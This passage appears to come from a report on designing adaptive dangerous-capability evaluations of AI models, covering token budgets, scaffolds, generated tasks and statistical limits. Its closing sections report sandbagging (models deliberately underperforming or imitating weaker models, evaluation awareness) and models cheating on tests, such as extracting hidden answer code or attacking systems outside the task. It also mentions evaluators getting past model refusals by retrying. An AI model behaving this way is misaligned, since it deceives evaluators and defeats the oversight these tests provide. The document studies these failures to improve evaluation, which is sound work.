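| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 |
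| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 |

The small gains in software engineering partly reflect the large budgets that evaluators already use there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but measures it from a baseline of 1 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget, which is tiny. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

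That would make cyber the area where low token budgets are most misleading, and the curves are consistent with that. All ten models that attempted the hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, which had stalled at a low level, and the newest, which had already completed most of the steps.

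Newer models also gained more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, though how many tokens they saved per solved task varied. A budget that was generous for last year's model can therefore be too small for this year's, and an evaluator who keeps it will underestimate the newer model more than the older one.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can put them all into one run or divide them among ten. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two, counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. At the highest budgets, dividing the tokens raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It added only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and six on TerminalBench. On those three benchmarks, one long run was better until the total budget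 was close to the maximum. The newest models gained the least from dividing the tokens, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues suggest in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that, for any one task, the number of tokens a successful run needs varies fairly little. If a task nearly always takes about 30 million tokens, ten runs of 10 million will all fail. Average scores rise smoothly because they combine many tasks, each of which becomes solvable at a different budget.

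Short runs are still useful when luck matters more than persistence, so an evaluator should try both short and long runs if she can. She should also consider whether an attacker would know which of the ten attempts had worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it didn't. A hacker usually sees whether an exploit works, but someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may not find out for weeks.

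### What larger budgets did to AISI's cyber results

AISI and Irregular first reported in March 2026 that low token limits were causing evaluations to understate models' cyber capabilities. They gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budgets on parts of their private test suites. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

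AISI also measured how the token budget changes 80% time horizons on its narrow tasks, which test single skills such as reverse engineering. For the leading models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator with an eight-hour pass mark would have reached opposite verdicts at the two budgets.

The 14-hour estimate is rough. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest narrow task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI said then that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later 14-hour estimate probably extrapolates beyond the longest task, though the models' horizons were clearly well above two hours.

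The estimated rate of progress also depends on the token budget. In February, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at a budget of 2.5 million tokens. It later found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applied to the February estimate, that would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. AISI keeps the lower limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and says that this understates what the models can do. The lower limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but results obtained with it shouldn't be used to judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold.

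A study by Lyptus Research supports the same conclusion. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that two leading models had 50% horizons of roughly three hours with 2 million tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* (2026), rerunning one model's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Part of that rise may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each task at either budget, rerunning only its failures would still raise its success rate from 50% to 75%. An evaluator can avoid this by resuming the unfinished runs where they stopped, or by rerunning every task.

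### How many tokens a task needs

Larger budgets matter most for long tasks, because a model needs more tokens to do more work. AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks and found that the tokens needed follow a power law:

tokens = c × hᵅ

Here h is the time a skilled person needs, c is a constant, and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if α is 1, and 1.6 times as many if α is 0.7.

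An evaluator can use this to set a budget once she has one reference point. The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and the lowest budget at which a model has completed it is 30 million tokens. That gives these minimum budgets for other attacks:

| Human time | Minimum tokens if α = 0.7 | Minimum tokens if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.7M | 1.5M |
| 8 hours | 16M | 12M |
| 40 hours | 49M | 60M |
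| 160 hours | 129M | 240M |

These estimates are for the successful run that uses the fewest tokens, so the actual limit should be several times higher. AISI allows 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, more than three times the minimum. With that limit, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Applying the same multiple to an eight-hour task gives a limit of 40–50 million tokens.

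Individual tasks can be far from the trend. GPT-5.5 always solved five of AISI's six longest narrow tasks within 2.5 million tokens, and Mythos Preview always solved all six, although the table suggests that tasks of that length need at least 12 million. The method would therefore have set their token limits much too high. Setting a limit too high does less harm than setting it too low, because a successful run can end early, while a low limit can make evaluators miss a threshold crossing.

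Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model might use more tokens. A longer task takes a model more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours, but a model can also spend extra tokens on the same task to get a better result. If an evaluator gives every task the same token limit, she can't tell whether the model fails the long tasks because they are harder or because it runs out of tokens. She should first scale the limit to the length of the task, then double it for some tasks to see whether the model does better.

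### Searching for a line on a map

Plotting task length against token budget gives a map of difficulty and effort. A line on this map separates the combinations at which the model succeeds more than half the time from the rest. Finding such a line with few measurements is called level-set estimation. A biologist faces the same problem when trying to find where in a lake the algae exceed a certain concentration.

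One simple rule, which Brent Bryan and colleagues published in 2005, gives each point on the map a score:

score = 1.96 × standard error − distance between the estimate and the level

The evaluator measures next at the point with the highest score. A negative score means the 95% interval at that point lies entirely on one side of the level, so the point needs no more runs. Here is an invented example with a level of 50%.

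| Tasks and budget | Estimated success rate | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, 10M tokens | 90% | 10 points | −20.4 |
| 8 hours, 10M tokens | 45% | 10 points | 14.6 |
| 8 hours, 50M tokens | 65% | 20 points | 24.2 |

The next run should be an eight-hour task with 50 million tokens. The estimate there is further from 50% than at 10 million, but much less certain.

The search goes faster if more tokens or shorter tasks never make success less likely. Then, if one point is above the line, so is every point with a larger token budget or a shorter task. This assumption is usually safe for token limits, but not for every kind of effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 35% on the video-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning setting at "none" and 18% at "low".

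To reach a verdict about a threshold, the evaluator only needs to know whether the model can do tasks at the pass mark with the most effort she is willing to consider, so she can set that limit from the start. This may cost less than expected. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the 27 straight failures that end the earlier example of Wald's test would cost at most about $1,600. Costs grow when evaluators want precise success rates across many tasks and models. If they need to save tokens, they can pause unfinished runs at 10 million, keep the simulated computers as they are, and continue only if the verdict is still undecided.

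A long run also provides the lower part of the capability curve without further runs, since the evaluator can check what the model had achieved by any earlier point. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this with finished security runs by replaying them as though each had a limit of $0.80. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on Cybench, the lower limit made almost no difference, but only because the original limit had also been low. Replaying a run cannot show how the model would have performed with a higher limit than the original.

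METR (2026) adds that a curve taken from one long run can differ from a curve built from separate runs at each budget. Someone with a week to finish a job works differently from someone with a day, and a model that is told its budget might too. METR doesn't know how large this effect is. A few separate short runs would show whether it matters for a particular test.

### When the curve looks flat

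Many evaluators raise the budget until performance stops improving. Kwa and colleagues, for example, set their token limits high enough to reach a plateau. But a curve can look flat by chance, so the evaluator needs a definition. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the end of the curve from the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

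They call growth weak if the slope is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a demanding standard for small tests, because a single run can decide whether growth counts as weak. With 71 puzzles and five runs each, one late success in the 355 runs gives a slope of 0.9 points, and two give 1.9. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, and one late success in its 60 runs gives a slope of 5.5 points.

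An upper limit on the gain from extra tokens is more informative than calling the results "flat". If 30 unfinished runs on different tasks continue from 25 million to 50 million tokens and none succeeds, the earlier 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of such runs that would succeed. Whether 10% is low enough depends on the pass mark.

The evaluator should also check how the runs ended. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, over 90% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept giving similar answers. More tokens alone would probably not have changed that, though a different scaffold might have. On TerminalBench, more than a third of the unsolved runs ended because the model ran out of tokens. A flat curve can also result from a limit on steps or time that stops the model before it has used all its tokens.

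Early progress within a single run is an even poorer guide to later scores. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could use the first 5–20% of a research agent's run to predict how its best score would change. None did better than assuming that the score would stay the same. Scores stayed flat for long stretches between sudden gains. Predictions were more useful when they drew on several runs of each task. When one model ranked tasks by room for improvement, the correlation with the actual ranking rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. An evaluator could use such predictions to decide which tasks deserve longer runs.

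AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a low score reflects low ability rather than a shortage of tokens. Its test is whether a model stops solving new tasks as the budget rises. Each minimum would apply to one kind of task and one generation of models. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off at smaller budgets than those of most later models, so a minimum based on the older two would have been too low for most of the later ones.

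AISI also wants to forecast the results of runs with high token limits from shorter runs. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs of at most 1 million tokens each were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation had 107 tasks with five runs each and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, which is over 1,300 times as many tokens if every run reaches its limit. However, they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve. Evaluators can therefore use a forecast from short runs to decide that a model needs a full test, but not to show that it is below a threshold, because they are looking for newly solvable attacks, which the forecast may miss.

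Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high at very low budgets, where almost no runs succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests using the budget at which it is lowest. That budget is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can lead an evaluator to the wrong conclusion about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose tokens cost $0.20 per million and every run uses its full budget. If 5 of 50 runs (10%) succeed with 10 million tokens each and 15 of 50 (30%) succeed with 50 million, the cost per success is $20 at the lower budget and $33 at the higher one. If the threshold is a 20% success rate, an evaluator who chose the lower budget would miss that the model had crossed it.

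### Choosing a scaffold

Elicitation effort includes the software around a model as well as the tokens it uses. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% at its highest reasoning setting in the standard set-up. With OpenAI software that manages what the model keeps in view, which R&D World calls a context-management adapter, it scored 99%, and the run cost $17,332 instead of $26,098. With the adapter and the reasoning setting at "none", it still scored 97%. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games, not dangerous tasks, but an evaluator who only raised the reasoning setting would have missed most of the gain and paid more.

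An evaluator can combine scaffolds, prompts and tools into far too many set-ups to test them all thoroughly. Successive halving searches them with fewer runs. With 16 set-ups, the evaluator tries each on five tasks and drops the worse half. She tries the remaining eight on ten tasks each, the best four on 20, and the last two on 40. Every round takes 80 runs, so the search takes 320, half as many as testing all 16 set-ups on 40 tasks each.

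The early rounds can mislead her if she also cuts the token budget to save money. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared four ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to work on 15 hard coding tasks.

| Method | Success with 1,000 tokens | Success with 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 60% | 73% |
| Several independent attempts | 80% | 78% |
| One agent that revises its work | 58% | 93% |
| A proposer and a reviewer | 62% | 91% |

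The method that did worst with 1,000 tokens did best with 5,000, so successive halving at 1,000 tokens would have dropped it in the first round. The proposer and reviewer would have stayed in, so the loss would have been small in this case, but keeping only the early leader would have given 78%. Using fewer tasks in the early rounds and giving every run its full token budget is safer.

Another option is to predict where each curve is heading before dropping any of them. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) combines successive halving with a statistical model that extends unfinished curves. This improved its scaling law estimates, but the curves came from simulated training runs and were much smoother than those of research agents, which rise in steps.

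### Keeping tuning and testing apart

If the evaluator chooses a set-up and measures the final score on the same tasks, luck will inflate the score. Suppose 16 set-ups all have a true success rate of 50%, and she tries each on 20 tasks. The best of them will typically score about 70%. With a pass mark of 60%, she would raise a false alarm about a model whose true success rate was well below it. She should therefore choose the set-up on one group of tasks, as METR does with its development set, and measure the final score on another. The two groups shouldn't contain near-copies of each other, because a prompt that describes the trick behind one task could also help the model solve its near-copy.

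An attacker can tune his prompts to the system he is attacking, so an evaluator may want to know what a model can do after days of tuning on one target. That is also a fair test, but she should count the tuning runs as attempts and report them as part of the effort.

The separation matters even more for fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. Evaluators use fine-tuning to draw out ability the model already has, for instance by teaching it to use their tools or to stop refusing harmful requests. If the examples resemble the test tasks too closely, the model may memorise solutions or learn a new skill, and the result will no longer describe the original model. The altered model may still be relevant if the original's weights are public, since anyone can then fine-tune it.

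Refusals need attention even without fine-tuning, because they look like failures in a table of results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Reading the failed runs helps to tell a lack of ability from refusals, broken tools and, more rarely, deliberate underperformance.

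Elicitation is often improvised, which makes it hard to judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough. According to its *Science of Evaluations* page, AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. At a minimum, such a protocol should make evaluators write down which set-ups they will compare, which tasks and budget they will use, and when they will stop tuning. They then commit to the best set-up before they open the test tasks. If the last few rounds of tuning brought large gains, more tuning would probably bring further gains, so a verdict of "below" is premature.

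### What an attacker could spend

No amount of elicitation proves that a greater effort would fail, so evaluators have to decide whose effort to match. They can get some guidance from the risk thresholds. Google DeepMind's level for biological and similar weapons concerns attackers with low to medium resources, while Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a well-funded team.

Cyber runs are surprisingly cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have public weights, but both were weaker than Opus 4.6 on the simulated network The Last Ones. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs with Opus, and one with $1 million could pay for more than 11,000. If each run had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the attacker with $1,000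 would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, and the one with $1 million would almost certainly succeed.

An evaluator can't match the second attacker by brute force. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% for one attack would take about 3,000 straight failures and cost around $255,000. But repeated runs against one target are correlated, so 11,000 attempts may all stop at the same step. The evaluator will probably learn more from longer runs, different scaffolds and an expert's help where the model gets stuck than from thousands of identical attempts.

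Tests can also make an attack look easier than it is. AISI's simulated networks in those runs had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real attacker who tries thousands of times risks being noticed by his target. A company that hosts its own model can also detect and ban him. Once he has downloaded the weights, no one can do that, and he can keep improving his scaffold for as long as he likes. For a model with public weights, evaluators should therefore assume more effort, including fine-tuning, and leave a wider buffer below the threshold.

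As tokens get cheaper, people with less money can run the same attack, so a verdict based on what an attacker can afford goes out of date. A verdict is more useful if it includes the limits of the testing, for example "below the threshold in runs of up to 100 million tokens, with the best of 16 scaffolds and no fine-tuning". Few published results are nearly this specific. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported scores on their five main benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

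## What an adaptive test can miss

Even a verdict that states its token budget and scaffolds depends on three assumptions: that the task bank contains the dangerous task, that success becomes less likely as tasks get harder, and that the model's results reflect its ability. An adaptive test relies heavily on these assumptions because it uses them to decide which tasks to skip.

### Tasks that nobody thought of

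If a task bank covers browsers and office networks but not industrial control systems, no selection rule will reveal that a model can attack a water plant. One remedy is to have another AI model write new tasks during the test.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used one model, the "scientist", to explore what another could do. At each step, the scientist received a random sample of earlier tasks and proposed a new one, with code to score it. It adjusted the task's difficulty based on the other model's results and discarded the proposal if it was too similar to existing tasks.

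With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new tasks, from Sudoku to legal interpretation, at about ten cents each. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though the automatic judge was slightly too generous. They agreed less on very difficult tasks, which is a drawback for danger evaluations because the hardest tasks matter most there.

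About 20% of proposed tasks were still new at the end of the search, so it had not exhausted the tasks it could find. Repeating the search with the same scientist, GPT-4o, produced much the same collection. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist produced 2,873 tasks, many of a kind that GPT-4o had not proposed. An evaluator looking for gaps in her task bank should therefore use several models to write tasks, since a single model will tend to miss the same kinds of task each time.

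*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing benchmark instead. A "profiler" model receives the questions that the tested model got right and wrong, along with the tested model's reasoning. It proposes a possible weakness, writes questions to test for it, and keeps a varied set of those that the tested model gets wrong. The method found hundreds of weaknesses, in areas from legal reasoning to online harassment, and used about a million input tokens for every 50 questions.

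A danger evaluation needs to find hidden strengths, so an evaluator would have to reverse the filter and keep the tasks that a model unexpectedly solves. Some of those successes will be due to luck. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 new tasks, it will solve about ten of them. The evaluator should test the model on new variants of each solved task before concluding that it has a new skill.

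*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) combines generated tasks with adaptive selection. An AI model divided mathematics into 78 capabilities and wrote 8,529 tasks to test them. The researchers then placed the capabilities on a map, with similar descriptions close together. A Gaussian process, a statistical method based on the assumption that nearby points have similar values, predicts the tested model's score at every point and how uncertain each prediction is. The search next tests whichever capability would most reduce uncertainty across the map.

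The researchers checked 180 of the tasks by hand. The automatic checker had accepted 159 of them, 158 correctly, and had wrongly rejected 14 others. The researchers also found that many tasks for the same capability were similar, so a model's results on them would provide less information than results on the same number of varied tasks.

The map can hide an isolated skill. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to score 30% on every type of attack, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and assumes a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring types. The model scores 10% on one type. The prediction for its neighbour is then

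30 + 0.9 × (10 − 30) = 12%,

with a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 8.7 points. If the developer has trained the model heavily on that neighbouring attack, its true score might be 80%, almost eight standard deviations above the prediction. The search will probably test other attacks first, because the prediction looks fairly certain. Random selection would have no reason to avoid it.

Afkanpour and colleagues fixed their list of capabilities before the search, so the search could not discover a capability missing from the list. None of these three experiments looked for a skill that could enable severe harm. Generating a simulated company network and checking that the attack on it is realistic would cost far more than ten cents.

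### Limits that no search can remove

Suppose the evaluator did have a complete list of the settings in which a model could be dangerous. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out how many tests she would still need. To estimate the success rate in each of m unrelated settings to within ε, she needs on the order of

m / ε²

runs, however cleverly she chooses them. For 20 types of attack and a margin of ten percentage points (ε = 0.1), that is on the order of 2,000 runs. Looking only for the most extreme setting doesn't reduce the number, because it could be any of them. Ruling out a success rate is cheaper than measuring it, but the evaluator still has to do it in every setting. The 59 straight failures that exclude a 5% success rate become 1,180 for 20 settings.

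She needs fewer runs if the settings overlap. She can then draw tasks from one mixture and count each result toward several settings, with more weight where that kind of task is more common. Apart from a constant, the number of runs becomes

(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε²

Here δ is the permitted chance of error, and V measures how poorly the best possible mixture covers the setting it covers worst. If 1,000 settings each use a different half of the same task bank, V is at most 1. With δ at 5%, the numerator above ε² is then about 20, compared with 1,000 for unrelated settings. But the weights are right only if the evaluator knows how common each task is in each setting, and nobody has those figures for future AI attacks.

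These formulas apply to average success rates. A claim that no request will ever get a working exploit out of a model is much harder to support, because a single exception refutes it. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, cannot in general certify claims of this kind.

The proof uses a system that behaves the same way on every input outside one hidden block. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, and a model is dangerous only on a block of one million. An evaluator who tries 100,000 inputs has at most a 9% chance of hitting the block. Choosing the inputs adaptively doesn't help, because every test outside the block gives the same result, so she can't tell whether she is getting closer.

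The proof covers simple logical circuits. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but have not proved them. Some rules are also easy to check, such as parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test on 20 random inputs.

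A language model's skills probably fall between these extremes. A model that can exploit one kind of flaw can usually exploit similar ones, which is why sampling works. But someone could deliberately train a model to have a narrow exception. Evaluators can therefore support a claim about the model's success rate on a stated family of tasks, but not a claim that no dangerous input exists.

### When a harder task is easier

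Adaptive tests save runs by assuming that a model that fails at one level would mostly fail at higher ones. *How to game the METR plot* describes an exception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of METR's one- to two-hour tasks but none of the two- to four-hour tasks. There were only about six of these longer tasks, and most were hacking contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model to hack. If so, the model failed more because of the tasks' subject than their length.

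The subject of a long task can also make it easier. When METR left out its public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from five tasks about optimising machine learning systems, on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. If the model had first failed a few tasks on other subjects, an adaptive test might never have reached these five.

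A single unlucky failure can have the same effect. Suppose a ladder has tasks of 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours, and the model's horizon is equally likely to be any of these. The pass mark is 32 hours, so only a 64-hour horizon is above it. The evaluator assumes a fairly steep curve, on which a model with a horizon of h hours solves a t-hour task with probability 1/(1 + (t/h)²). She starts with a 1-hour task as a precaution. The model's true horizon is 64 hours, but it fails the task because a tool crashes.

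| Stage | 1-hour horizon | 4-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon | 64-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After failing a 1-hour task | 89% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| After also solving a 64-hour task | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| After failing a 1-hour task, if the curve allows for slips | 71% | 14% | 7% | 7% |

On the steep curve, a model with a 64-hour horizon fails a 1-hour task only about once in 4,000 attempts, so the crash leaves the correct answer with almost no probability. The expected information gain is now 0.11 bits for a 4-hour task and 0.004 bits for a 64-hour one, so the search stays with the easier tasks. The search can recover if the evaluator continues. Successes on one 4-hour task and two 16-hour tasks would raise the probability that the model is above the pass mark to 17%. But if she stops as soon as that probability falls below 1%,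 the test will already have ended with the wrong verdict.

Evaluators can guard against this by running a few much harder tasks as spot checks, regardless of which tasks the search selects. In this example, a single success on a 64-hour task also restores the probability to 17%. A model with a 64-hour horizon solves half of such tasks, so four spot checks would include at least one success 94% of the time. Spot checks are less likely to detect narrow skills. If the model can solve only one hard task in ten, four checks would include a success 34% of the time, and the evaluator would need 29 checks for a 95% chance of seeing one.

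Another protection is to use a success curve that never reaches 100%. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* describes a version of item response theory in which even very able people sometimes fail easy questions. The last row of the table uses a maximum success rate of 95%. After the crash, the 64-hour horizon still has a probability of 7%, so the test continues.

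METR's comparison of curves included one that caps success at 99.5% and a local regression that allows success to rise again on longer tasks. Both predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the usual curve, so an evaluator may be able to allow for these possibilities without losing accuracy.

In exams for people, the problem can last through a long test. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that early mistakes by able students could cause considerable underestimation even in adaptive tests with 45 questions. Lucky guesses by weak students caused much less bias. This asymmetry is bad for a danger evaluation, because underestimating a strong model leads to a missed threshold crossing. The bias shrank when Rulison and Loken allowed for slips and used a weaker prior.

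### Models that hold back

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To hide an ability only from evaluators, a model would need to recognise when it was being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this recognition inside Llama-3.3-70B with probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the best probe could tell them apart 83% of the time. Another probe, which worked better on new data, was run on four sets of deception tests and classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like, depending on the set.

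A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, and Nguyen and colleagues had to instruct theirs to underperform. Its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity then fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. This attempt was easy to spot, because random guessing among four options would score about 25%, and a model that scores well below that must know many of the answers.

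A model that hid its ability more carefully would score like a weaker one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch this. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, changing prompts and probing the models' internals. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three of the others. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

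The sandbagging models were hardest to detect when the first team had trained them to imitate a real weaker model. This is a problem for adaptive tests because such a model will succeed and fail where the success curve predicts, and the evaluator will get a precise estimate of the weaker model's ability instead of the tested model's.

Longer testing doesn't solve the problem. The earlier example of Wald's test used a dangerous success rate of 20% and a safe one of 5%. If a dangerous model deliberately failed a random three-quarters of the runs it could have passed, its success rate would fall to the safe 5%. The test would take about 45 runs on average instead of 20, but the chance of a missed crossing would still rise from about 0.9% to 94%.

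### Models that cheat

Cheating has the opposite effect, because a model gets credit for a task that it didn't solve by permitted means. METR (2026) could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of the model's cheating. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold.

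| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This can be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

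How the evaluator counts cheating matters only for some thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol would be above a two-hour threshold under all three treatments, but at 20 hours the result would depend on the treatment. METR judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but based that judgment on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

Models also cheat in tests of dangerous capabilities. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that the rate depends more on how developers train their models than on capability.

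After an undetected cheat, an adaptive test moves the model to a harder task, where it may have no honest way to succeed and more reason to cheat again. Suppose a safe model succeeds honestly in 5% of runs and cheats successfully in another 6%. In the same example of Wald's test, it would appear to succeed in 11% of runs, and the chance of a false alarm would rise from about 6% to about 60%.

### What detection can do

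Reading transcripts is the most direct way to catch cheating. AISI uses a language model to monitor each run, and its staff also read transcripts before publishing capability results. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but acknowledges that the monitor misses some cases. Asking the models is not enough, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

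The timing of the review also matters in an adaptive test. If an evaluator discovers a cheat after 50 more runs, she can correct the score, but she has already chosen those 50 tasks using a false result. She should review at least the surprising results before they influence the next batch. If she finds a cheat, she should close the loophole and run the task again. If she can't, she can calculate the verdict twice, counting the doubtful runs first as successes and then as failures. If the verdict is the same both times, she doesn't need to decide how to count those runs.

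Transcripts are less useful against sandbagging, where they didn't help Taylor and colleagues' investigators. Another clue is a pattern of results that doesn't fit the success curve, such as failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones. A standard way to measure how surprising a result is, when the predicted chance of success is p, is

(result − p)² / (p(1 − p)),

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the curve is right, this averages 1 over many runs. For a task with a 95% chance of success, a failure scores 19 and a success 0.05, so unexpected failures stand out. For a task with a 50% chance, both results score exactly 1. An adaptive test made up entirely of such tasks would therefore never show a misfit on this measure, even if the model were choosing its failures deliberately.

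This is another reason to include some very easy and very hard tasks, though they can only show that something is wrong, not why. A model might fail easy tasks because it is holding back, because a tool is broken or because it has an unusual mix of skills. If it is imitating a weaker model well, its pattern of results will look normal.

Internal probes don't rely on a model's answers, which may understate its abilities. In Taylor and colleagues' game, they correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many of the tests. But they also reacted to harmless habits that the opposing team had trained into the models, such as frequent use of double negatives. Probes also need access to a model's internal activity, which outside evaluators often lack. For now, a positive result from a probe is a good reason to investigate further, but a negative result is only weak evidence that a model isn't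 sandbagging.

Training worked better. Each sandbagging model recovered its full performance after the investigators trained it on one correct answer to a question from the test. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because she can train every model this way before testing and use the higher score, provided the example doesn't teach it a new skill.

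The remedy works only if the evaluator has a correct solution to a task of the right kind, because training on other tests, or training the models not to refuse, failed. For the hardest attack tasks, perhaps nobody has one. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their models, which they built from a single original model, may be easier to restore than one that developed sandbagging by itself.

### Are fixed tests safer?

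Gao, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*, argue that adaptive exams are especially vulnerable to careless mistakes, guesses and cheating, because one misleading answer affects the choice of later questions. Their remedy gives more weight to answers on questions that match the person's estimated ability. It improved accuracy in simulations, including for people who answered normally. An evaluator should be careful with such weights, because a success on a task far above a model's estimated ability might be either a fluke or the dangerous skill she is looking for.

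Other research on human exams is more favourable to adaptive testing. *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* found that irregular answer patterns were more common in a conventional test than in one that sent people to easier or harder sections. *Guess Again* (2011) used data from a live adaptive exam and found that the effect of a string of correct answers depended on its length and position, the exam section and the person's ability. But human candidates rarely try to look less able than they are, so these studies provide little evidence about sandbagging.

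Cheating can distort the results of fixed tests too. On METR's suite, which is fixed, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270. But a false result in a fixed test doesn't change which tasks the model gets, so evaluators can rescore the runs later and still have results from the whole range of difficulty. An adaptive test that stopped early may not have collected the results they need.

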